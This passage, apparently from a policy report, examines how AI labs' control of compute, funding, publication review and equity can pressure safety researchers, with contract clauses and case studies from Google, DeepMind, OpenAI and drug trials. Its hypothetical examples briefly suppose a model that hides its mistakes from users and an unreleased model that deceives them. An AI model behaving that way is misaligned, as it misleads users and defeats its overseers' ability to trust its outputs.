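| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Total units for the team | | 80 | 20 | 20 |

The main weakness is the phrase "secured to date", which fixes the amount while everything else at the lab grows. If OpenAI had promised 20% of its capacity in each year, the team would have received 20, 60, 180 and 540 units, or 800 in total, which is 40 times as much as 20 units spread over four years.

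On the reading in the last column, OpenAI owed the team less than one unit by May 2024, ten months after the pledge. It could have refused nearly every request up to then and still kept its word, because it had until July 2027 to deliver the rest. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence, not to the team itself, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that other teams used for related work could therefore count toward the pledge. Kahn's reporting is good evidence that the team got much less than it had been led to expect, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written.

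### Terms for computing power

A researcher should ask for computing power in a unit the lab cannot redefine, such as hours on a named type of chip, with a conversion rate for newer chips. A budget in dollars is riskier if the lab sets its own internal price, because doubling the price halves what she can run. The clause should also list the AI models she may run, since chips are of little use for studying a model she can't access.

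A fixed quantity becomes a smaller share of the lab's capacity as the lab grows, but a lab would be reckless to promise a fifth of a capacity it cannot predict. One compromise is to promise the larger of a fixed amount and a small share of current capacity. With the capacities in the table, "5 units or 2% of capacity, whichever is larger" gives the team 5, 6, 18 and 54 units over the four years. The total of 83 is about four times the fixed 20 units, but uses only about 2% of the lab's computing over that period.

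The timing of delivery can matter as much as the total amount of computing power. Suppose a researcher needs 500 chips for the two weeks before a launch, or 168,000 chip-hours. A lab could supply about the same number of hours by giving her 19 chips for a year, but she would have nothing to report until long after the launch. She needs delivery dates and, for a few short periods, priority in the queue. The lab may have to interrupt a training run or slow down a product to give her priority, so she will probably have to limit it to a few days each quarter and let the lab postpone them once.

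A delivery log is much cheaper. It records each request, the date, the amount delivered and, after a refusal, who refused and why. A log at OpenAI could have shown whether the shortage began before or after November 2023. Labs may object that the entries would reveal the size of their training runs, but they can address this by restricting who reads the log and leaving out other teams' figures.

The last protection is notice before withdrawal. It stops executives from taking the chips away in the week an unwelcome result appears, but it also prevents them from moving chips quickly for good reasons. An exception for security emergencies is sensible if the lab has to make up the lost hours afterwards. With invented numbers, the whole clause could read:

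> The lab will provide 800,000 hours a year on chip X, or the equivalent on newer chips at the rate in the annex, with at least 200,000 in each quarter. Once a quarter the team may reserve 500 chips for 14 days. The lab may postpone each reservation once, by up to ten days. It will log all requests, deliveries and refusals. It will give 90 days' written notice before reducing these amounts. In a security emergency it may reduce them without this notice, but it will make up the lost hours within 60 days.

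This clause would also have a drawback for the team. If the team's plans change and it needs fewer hours, the chips may sit idle, and the lab will remember this at the next negotiation. A right to carry unused hours into the next quarter, up to a limit, reduces the waste and removes the temptation to run pointless experiments in the last week of the quarter.

### Terms for money

Money is simpler to secure than compute because somebody else can hold it. A funder can pay in advance or put the money in escrow, where a neutral third party releases it when agreed conditions are met. Those conditions should be events the funder can't influence, such as the delivery of a report, and never the funder's satisfaction with it.

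Escrow ties up money that the lab could invest elsewhere. If a lab sets aside $1.2 million for a project that spends it evenly over two years, the average balance is $600,000. At a 5% annual return elsewhere and no interest on the account, the lab gives up about $60,000 over the two years, plus the holder's fee. The funder also loses the chance to stop a project that has clearly failed, but the agreement can let it recover unspent money if the researcher ends the work or an outside reviewer finds that it cannot continue.

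A grant for several years gives some of the same protection as an escrow account. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The donor had earlier granted the institute $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research agenda. General support lets a group choose its own questions, though the donor still decides whether to renew.

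The best-known evidence on long funding terms comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, with those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. HHMI appoints people for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. If it does not renew an appointment, it phases the money out over two years. NIH grants are typically shorter and tied to a particular project, and the money can end abruptly.

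HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the HHMI investigators, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

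HHMI funding raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking more risks.

The weighting could correct only for differences that appeared in the scientists' records, and HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that the records didn't show. HHMI also offers generous budgets and prestige, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a longer term. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a scheme for a small elite would work as well on a larger scale. Azoulay himself is unsure whether it would.

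The comparison probably applies to the choice of questions. A safety researcher with five years of funding can risk trying something that may not work, especially if her contract does not allow the funding to be ended over one failed project. The comparison applies much less well to unwelcome conclusions. HHMI's scientists were not testing a product that HHMI sold, so the study could not show whether long funding makes people more willing to report results that would cost their funder money.

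### When most of the money comes from a few donors

Researchers who leave a lab for a nonprofit may end up depending on one donor instead of one employer. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, Coefficient Giving directs 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. This estimate is rough. The article describes the underlying $336 million in one place as the grantmaker's spending on AI safety since 2017, and in another as its spending on all causes since 2011. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group that Coefficient Giving had turned down for $1 million, described the situation as "effectively one big funder".

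The article's most striking example is Redwood Research, whose annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Such a drop can exaggerate the change in a charity's finances, because American charities generally record all of an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised, so a year of high revenue can be followed by one with almost none. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at that rate. The figures still show how much a group's finances can depend on a few large funding decisions.

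Some of these donors have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating method.

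Coefficient Giving has publicly agreed that the field needs more funders. In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of a group's budget, and that it was less comfortable with its share of other AI grantees' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's. The newsletter found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had affected any grant. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. These cuts are fair evidence against crude favouritism, though nobody knows what SaferAI's ratings would be with a different funder. One innocent reason for the shortage of donors is that few people know enough about the subject to judge a proposal.

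More money may soon come from people with even closer ties. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the stock market listing should make it easier to turn that wealth into grants. Nonprofits could then depend less on Coefficient Giving but more on Anthropic's value.

Having several funders reduces the harm that any one of them can do. Suppose a nonprofit spends $1 million a year and has $400,000 in reserve. If a donor who provides 80% of the budget leaves, the reserve lasts six months. If four donors provide 25% each and one leaves, the reserve lasts 19 months, which is long enough to finish most studies and look for a replacement. The drawback is that the nonprofit has to write four applications and four sets of reports, and deal with four opinions about what it should study.

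The benefit of having four donors disappears if they all rely on the same adviser or hold shares in the same lab, because they may well stop giving at the same time. A group should ask where each donor's money comes from and whose advice the donor follows. It can also ask a donor with a stake in a lab to disclose the stake, commit the money for several years and give up any right to see findings about that lab before publication.

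## Writing a right to publish

A donor loses little by giving up the right to see findings before publication. A lab has more reason to keep the right to review its own staff's work, because a draft about an unreleased model may contain trade secrets, users' private conversations or details that would help an attacker. A researcher can therefore expect the lab to read her paper first, and her freedom to disclose her findings depends on what the lab may do under the contract after reading it.

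### How a review becomes a veto

The details differ between labs, but a review before publication goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher enters her draft in an internal system some weeks before a conference or journal deadline.
2. Her manager and a colleague who knows the subject check its quality.
3. Lawyers and security staff look for trade secrets, personal data and inventions the lab may want to patent.
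4. If the subject is delicate, policy, communications or product staff read the draft too.
5. A senior person approves it, asks for changes or refuses.
6. The researcher submits the paper, and may need fresh approval for the final version.

Quality and patent checks are fairly safe for the researcher because the reviewers have a specific question to answer. Policy, communications and product staff have a vaguer task, since almost any finding about a product's faults could embarrass the company. If the rules don't list the grounds for refusal, these staff can object to a paper's tone, timing or subject. They also have a conflict of interest, because their own success depends on press coverage and sales.

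A lab can block a paper by delaying its approval. Suppose a researcher hands in her draft on 1 September for a conference whose submissions close on 1 October, and the lab approves it without changes on 10 October. If the next suitable conference closes in late January, missing the deadline by nine days delays her submission by nearly four months, and by then the lab may have replaced the model she tested. A right of appeal could help, but not much if the executive who held up the paper also hears the appeal.

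### Google's reviews in 2020 and 2021

Google added a review of "sensitive topics" in June 2020, according to employees quoted in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report published by Insurance Journal. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing any of dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. Because the consultation came before the research, it could affect which questions researchers chose as well as what they published.

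Reuters found at least three papers in which reviewers had asked for more favorable treatment of Google's technology. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation and political polarization. The published version said instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed every reference to Google's products.

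Another of the papers showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, complained to hundreds of colleagues that Google's lawyers had made the team change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", according to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google denied that the lawyers wanted to control the tone and said they had corrected inaccurate legal terms. That could explain why the lawyers deleted "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it hardly explains why they replaced "dangers".

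The best-known dispute involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and biases. She submitted it for internal review on 7 October 2020 and Google approved it the next day, according to a staff letter described by Vice. In late November, Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it.

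In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Gebru recalls hearing that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a list of objections that he could read aloud to her but not hand over. Gebru sent back six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. She then offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the work and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. Google ended her employment the following day. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

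Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published the reply to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. In response, the staff letter said that 41% of Google's internal approvals came after the deadline. It also said that Gebru had not received written feedback or a chance to revise, though the final version was not due for over a month, according to VentureBeat (2020).

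Google and Gebru disagree about the paper's quality and how she left, but their accounts of the process are similar. Google's leaders objected after the company had approved the paper, and they would not tell her whom they had consulted. Google later said managers had feared she would spread their feedback around the company. Authors normally fix missing citations by adding them, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. None of this proves that Google was protecting a product, and some colleagues suspected a turf war between internal teams. But because Google did not name its reviewers or put its reasons in writing, it had no good way to show that its motives were better.

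Dean admitted in February 2021 that the review of sensitive topics "is and was confusing", and Google promised clearer rules and no extra vetting for most papers. But Simonite reported that a Google source later said sensitive or commercial projects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report drew on seven current and former scientists. The company could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and it blocked others entirely. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had withheld work that showed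 its own models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported that it blocked some papers on rivals' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile.

DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and had changed its policy to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. Delaying a paper to keep a valuable technique from competitors is ordinary business. The reported decisions about unflattering comparisons are more worrying, because they would make the published record more favourable to the company than the evidence is. However, the accounts come from unnamed staff, and nobody outside the company can count the papers it stopped. Tighter vetting could explain the fall in its yearly number of papers on extreme risks, but so could a shift of staff towards products.

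At OpenAI, complaints about publishing came from people who study the effects of AI on society. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, gave "more freedom to publish" as one of his reasons for leaving. OpenAI disbanded the team when he left in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the economic research team had left.

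OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should also work on solutions because it makes the technology. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it gives a reviewer a reason to hold back a paper that describes a problem without solving it. The economists' reporting line adds to the concern. According to Gizmodo, they work under the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who reports to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. That department argues OpenAI's case to governments.

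OpenAI has since published research on job losses, so the subject is not forbidden. Its economists estimated in 2026 that 18% of American jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, according to Morningstar. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects. But the study's main message was reassuring, and an alarming estimate would be a harder test of the company's willingness to publish. Cunningham now works on evaluation methods at METR.

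### What drug trials reveal

Medicine has had the same disputes for decades, and researchers there have been able to read the contracts. In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent. The company said her study was flawed, and her contract required its written consent to publish. She withdrew the paper from the Journal of the American Medical Association in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, because the university would not defend her against a lawsuit. The journal published it in 1997.

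Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, concluded in 1996 that a drug she was testing for the company Apotex was losing its effect in some patients. When she moved to warn them, Apotex stopped her trials and threatened legal action under a confidentiality agreement. Apotex disputed her findings, and regulators later approved the drug for some patients. An independent inquiry in 2001 agreed that Olivieri had a duty to warn her patients and criticized her university and hospital for failing to support her.

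The University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals then agreed to reject contracts that stop researchers from disclosing risks to patients. In the same year, the editors of leading medical journals said they might reject papers if a sponsor controlled the decision to publish. Their rule helps even authors with little bargaining power, because a drug company has to give up its veto to publish in a prestigious journal. AI conferences could adopt a similar rule, but AI labs need conferences less than drug companies need journals, because labs can announce results on their own websites.

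*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) measured how often sponsors controlled publication, using the protocols, or detailed plans, of 44 industry trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. The sponsor had some control over publication in 40 of the trials (91%) and could have prevented it in half, because it owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers mentioned these constraints. The constraints were similar in another 44 protocols from 2004.

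A later, larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned a publication agreement. In 393 of these (86%), the company could reject a paper or at least review it, while in 39 the researchers were free to publish.

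Kasenda and colleagues then compared the protocols with the published papers. They found papers for 268 trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those papers (74%) did not mention the agreement. In another 25, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained a restriction. Readers therefore could not rely on an author's statement, or the absence of one, to tell whether the author had been free to publish.

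The 86% figure counts both company vetoes and rights to review and comment, because many protocols were too ambiguous to separate the two. Kasenda and colleagues also did not ask the trial researchers whether companies had used these rights. Companies and researchers published 61% of the trials with restrictions and 72% of those without, but the second group had only 39 trials, most of them led by academics, so the difference may have other causes. The protocols are also more than 20 years old.

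Universities seem to have known that letting sponsors veto publication was hard to defend. In *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, Mello and colleagues (2005) surveyed administrators at 122 American medical schools, and 107 schools took part. About 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analysis. A company with those powers needs a veto less because it can shape the conclusion before anyone objects.

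### A clause for employees and grantees

An AI researcher could ask for a clause like this one, in which the time limits are only illustrative:

> The lab may review a manuscript for 30 days after receiving it and may comment on any part. It may require the author to remove a passage only if the passage would (a) disclose a trade secret of a kind listed in the annex, (b) weaken the security of the lab's systems or expose private data, or (c) materially help someone to cause serious harm. Results of safety tests are not trade secrets. The lab will identify each passage it wants removed and give its reason in writing. If it does not do so within the 30 days, it consents to publication. The lab may not require changes to findings, conclusions or tone. The author may state that the lab removed material, and on which of these grounds. A referee whom both sides have named in advance will settle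 any dispute within 14 days.

The table applies the clause to the reported cases, assuming that the accounts are accurate.

| What the lab reportedly did | Would the clause permit it? |
|---|---|
| Ordered the retraction of an approved paper for ignoring relevant research | No. The lab could only comment |
| Replaced "dangers" with "risks" | No |
| Removed the names of its own products | Only if a name revealed a secret |
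| Held back a new technique for six months | Yes, and for longer, if the technique is a listed trade secret |
| Withheld results in which its model did badly | No, for safety tests. Other results depend on the annex |
| Blocked a paper on a rival's vulnerability | It could remove details that help attackers, but not the finding |
| Required consultation before a study began | The clause does not cover this |

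The closed list of grounds gives the most protection, but a lab could get around it by calling nearly everything a trade secret, so the annex should name specific kinds of trade secret, such as model weights and training methods. Labs will resist the sentence on safety tests because a result can reveal that an unreleased model exists or how capable it is. As a compromise, the contract could let the lab hold back results about an unreleased model for six months or until its release, whichever comes first. For drug trials, Kasenda and colleagues similarly accept a limited delay for a pending patent but not a general appeal to confidentiality.

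The fixed review period also binds the researcher, who has to finish her paper 30 days before a deadline. Few researchers manage that, and Gebru's single day would not have been enough. If every new version restarts the review period, the lab can delay her by asking for small corrections, but if none does, she could add a secret on the last day. The contract could instead give the lab seven more days to review only the changed passages.

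**Consent by silence** makes the lab bear the consequences of its own delays. However, reviewers who receive forty drafts in the week before a major conference may let a harmful one through. The contract could let the lab extend the review period once, by 14 days, if it names a specific hazard, but it should not allow an extension merely because the lab's lawyers are busy.

The ban on changing conclusions would have covered most of the edits that Carlini described. But a lab can sometimes change a conclusion by removing facts. Suppose a researcher tests three models, and only the third, which is unreleased, deceives its users. If the lab removes the third model's results as secret, the rest of the paper is true but misleadingly reassuring. The referee should therefore be able to ask whether the remaining text gives a fair picture, and to allow a sentence such as "one further model behaved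 differently".

**The right to mention a removal** corrects the silence that Kasenda and colleagues found in three-quarters of the medical papers. It places little burden on the lab if the notice gives only the reason for the removal and the approximate amount of missing text. Simonite mentions a proposal from the founding editors of an AI ethics journal that goes further and would have industry researchers disclose who vetted their work. Outside evaluators can negotiate similar notices for redacted reports.

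**The referee** must understand the research and be someone the lab trusts with secrets, so few people will qualify. The lab will probably pay the referee and will meet the same one in many disputes, while each researcher may have only one dispute, so the referee may be tempted to favor the lab. A fixed term that the lab cannot cut short would reduce that temptation. The referee's 14 days bring the longest ordinary wait to 44 days, far shorter than DeepMind's reported embargo.

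A grantee needs less of this clause. If a lab gives a university researcher money but no confidential material, it has no secrets to protect, so sending the lab a copy of the paper a week or two before publication should be enough. If the grant includes access to an unreleased model, the full clause makes sense. In both cases, the lab can ask for a statement that the paper does not represent its views, which addresses its concern about its reputation without removing anyone as an author.

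The clause cannot protect a study that never starts. Under a rule like the one on sensitive topics, a lab could discourage a project in its first week and never receive a manuscript to review. The contract can limit publication review to finished drafts, but it must also protect the researcher's funding, computing power and data so that she can produce one.

### When a finding is dangerous

Some people object that a right to publish is reckless in AI safety. A paper might explain how to remove a model's safeguards, or which prompts get it to give instructions for making a pathogen. The researcher may underestimate the harm, and because publications help her career, she has a conflict of interest too. The lab may also know about similar attacks she doesn't know about.

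This is a good argument for letting someone block hazardous details, as the clause does, but a weaker one for letting the lab suppress the finding itself. A researcher can usually report that a safeguard fails, how often, and on what kind of request, without printing the words that defeat it. Computer security has a related practice, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and publishes after a set time. Google's Project Zero team generally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI lab could have the same period to repair a safeguard, though some faults in a model can't be fixed quickly.

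In a few cases even the conclusion may be dangerous to publish, for example if a weapons maker could learn from it that a particular approach works. The referee should then be able to withhold the whole paper. To keep this power from becoming a general veto, the contract could require the lab to give the full paper to a government body with the right expertise, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and to justify the decision again every six months. This would still keep the finding from the public, but at least one institution outside the lab would know about it.

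Referees will sometimes block harmless research and sometimes allow harmful research to be published. Publication cannot be undone, so it is reasonable for them to lean towards caution on biological weapons or attacks on critical systems. The same caution makes no sense for an embarrassing comparison between two chatbots. If the contract lists the grounds for blocking publication, the lab has to say which kind of harm it means.

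### Why labs allow publication at all

One reason labs don't avoid all these arguments by forbidding publication is that scientists will accept lower pay in order to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and higher pay. Employers who let researchers publish and follow their own interests offered lower salaries. This discount did not show up when he compared offers made to different people.

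Stern's sample was small and came from another field, but AI researchers also seem to care about publishing. One of the Financial Times's sources called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and ITdaily reported that some people had left DeepMind because of the restrictions. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggests that the tighter publication rules may have contributed. Rivals' pay offers and shares in companies about to go public also changed over this period, and DeepMind turned towards products, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the publication rules.

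Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, explain when an employer gains by leaving scientists in control. In a simplified version of their model, a project succeeds with probability p if the scientist takes the commercially useful route, and success is worth V. Left alone, she takes that route with probability α. If the employer directs her, she always takes it, but she demands extra pay to make up for the chance, 1 − α, that she would have preferred another route. The extra pay is (1 − α)z, where z is how much she dislikes following the route she did not want. The employer's gain from directing her is therefore

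(1 − α)(pV − z)

which is positive only if pV is greater than z. With invented numbers, let z be 30 and p be 0.1. For an early idea with V = 200, pV is 20, so the employer does better to leave her free. Close to a launch, V might be 2,000, which makes pV 200, and the employer takes control.

The model is about choosing research, but the same incentive probably applies to publishing it. A Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, the company's main sources of income. So a lab may sincerely offer broad freedom while a subject is remote from its business, then regret the offer when the subject becomes a product. At Google, large language models went from a remote subject to a product.

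Aghion and his co-authors argue that universities have an advantage because they can commit to leaving scientists in control, while companies are tempted to take control back. A written clause gives a lab some of the same ability to commit. A lab that attracts people with a general promise of openness can pay them less from the first day, but they learn how its review works only when they submit a paper. Before accepting a lower salary for the freedom to publish, a recruit can ask how many papers the lab reviewed last year, how many it delayed or refused, and who made those decisions.

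## Setting pay, equity and bonuses

Salary is often the smaller part of a lab researcher's pay. OpenAI's stock-based pay has averaged about $1.5 million per employee (Jacobs, *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*). The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026) reported that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent about £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on equity awards in 2025, for an average of 110 staff. That is about £2.3 million each, two-thirds of it in equity. These averages cover all kinds of staff, so safety researchers may earn more or less.

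An unwelcome finding can affect each part of a researcher's pay in a different way.

| Part of pay | What she can lose after an unwelcome finding | Who has most control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Her next raise, or all of it if the lab dismisses her | Her manager |
| Performance bonus | Some or all of it, if it depends on a launch or on her manager's opinion | Her manager or a pay committee |
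| Vested equity | Part of its value, if the lab's valuation falls | Investors, through the price they will pay |
| Unvested equity | Part of its value if the valuation falls, and all of it if she leaves | Anyone who can dismiss her |
| Retention payment | All of it, if she leaves before a set date | Anyone who can dismiss her |
| Access to tender offers | The chance to turn her shares into cash | The lab, sometimes with investors |

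A retention payment rewards an employee for staying. The lab may pay it in instalments, or pay it all upfront and demand it back if she leaves early. Many companies also give employees new equity each year, so a manager can penalize a researcher by giving her a smaller grant than her colleagues get.

### What a finding could cost

Suppose a hypothetical researcher holds $4 million of vested equity and $2 million of unvested equity. She discovers that a model hides its mistakes from users, and publishing this would cut the lab's valuation by 5%. Her vested equity would lose $200,000. If publishing also brings a 10% chance of dismissal, and dismissal means forfeiting her unvested equity, her expected loss rises by another $200,000. If she keeps her job, her unvested equity still falls by 5%, which adds $90,000 after accounting for the 90% chance that she stays. Her total expected loss is $490,000.

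The lab offers $50,000 to anyone who finds a serious fault. That covers about a tenth of her expected loss.

However, a 5% fall would have taken about $75 billion off Anthropic's valuation when the company listed its shares, and few safety findings would do that. If the valuation fell by only 0.1%, her vested equity would lose $4,000, while the risk of dismissal would still cost her about $200,000. So for most findings, the unvested equity probably puts more pressure on her, even though it is worth half as much.

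The example also assumes that the fault would stay hidden if she said nothing. Suppose instead that it has a 20% chance of causing an accident that cuts the valuation by 25%. Silence then costs shareholders 5% on average, the same as publishing, so her vested shares give her no reason to keep quiet. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a working paper on executives, describes a similar argument, that long-term shareholders benefit when fraud is stopped early, but also cites evidence against it. The argument is weaker if she can sell her shares in a tender offer before the accident, because the buyer would bear the loss.

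### Stock options and whistleblowing

Research on accounting fraud offers some evidence on whether equity keeps ordinary employees quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a set price. Employees with options can profit from false accounts, which usually push up a company's share price.

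The researchers used a Stanford database of shareholder lawsuits to find 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The alleged violations covered 1,243 company-years, according to AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The researchers compared these companies with companies that had faced no such allegation, drawn from a database of executive pay.

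Companies accused of misreporting granted their ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 1.62% at the comparison companies. The rate fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped, according to Fortune (2017). Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those with one.

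Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by granting employees stock options. But a fast-growing company that is short of cash may grant more options for ordinary reasons and also be more tempted to falsify its accounts. The sample leaves out fraud that never led to a lawsuit, including cases where employees' silence kept it hidden. The researchers also inferred managers' motives from the timing of the grants. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence largely circumstantial and said further research would have to rule out other explanations.

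*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies manipulated their earnings more when they increased staff options, mainly by changing real business activities rather than accounting estimates. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. This makes the incentive more plausible, but the study did not measure whether employees reported the manipulation.

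Bad news can also reduce the value of options by a much larger percentage than that of shares, especially when the exercise price is close to the share price. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89 in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At the listing price of $83, exercising an option at that average price would yield $80.11. A 5% fall in the share price would reduce that gain by $4.15, or about 5%. If the exercise price were $75, the gain would be only $8, and the same fall would cut it by more than half.

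Other research suggests that money matters less. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study in which concern for others was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing, while people's concern for their own jobs was largely unrelated. People who cared more about loyalty to their immediate group were less likely to speak up. Such loyalty may matter at a lab where colleagues are also close friends, and no change to the equity plan would remove it.

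### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he told Axios he left with no equity because employees had to stay for six months before it vested. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, in reply to people who suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing.

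Giving up the equity made Coxon more credible, but he still had a conflict of interest because he held equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in the future. His resignation is therefore evidence that unvested equity does not keep everyone at a lab, but it is little evidence of whether equity would have stopped him from reporting a particular fault.

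A shorter cliff would have had mixed effects. If his shares had vested monthly over four years from his first day, he could have left with a twelfth of his grant. Resigning would have cost him less, but he would have kept a financial interest in the company he was warning about.

### Shorter cliffs and larger awards

OpenAI made that change nine months before Coxon resigned. It had cut its vesting cliff from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025, and in December it told staff that it would drop the cliff altogether, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The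 company didn't want them to fear losing their jobs before they received any equity.

Removing the vesting cliff also helps new safety researchers, though competition for staff seems to be the main reason for the change. Suppose a researcher has 4,800 shares that vest monthly over 48 months, and the lab dismisses her after five months because of a finding. Without a cliff she keeps 500 shares instead of none, but she still loses the other 4,300.

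Meanwhile, labs have given people more reasons to stay. In 2025 Meta tried to recruit senior AI researchers and executives with pay offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a few of them as high as $1 billion. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reported that Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, which responded that August with one-time bonuses for some research and engineering staff. Some of these bonuses were worth millions. If such a bonus depends on staying, it acts like unvested equity, except that its value does not change with the share price. A researcher who is due $1 million next March has a strong reason to postpone an argument with the lab until the money is paid.

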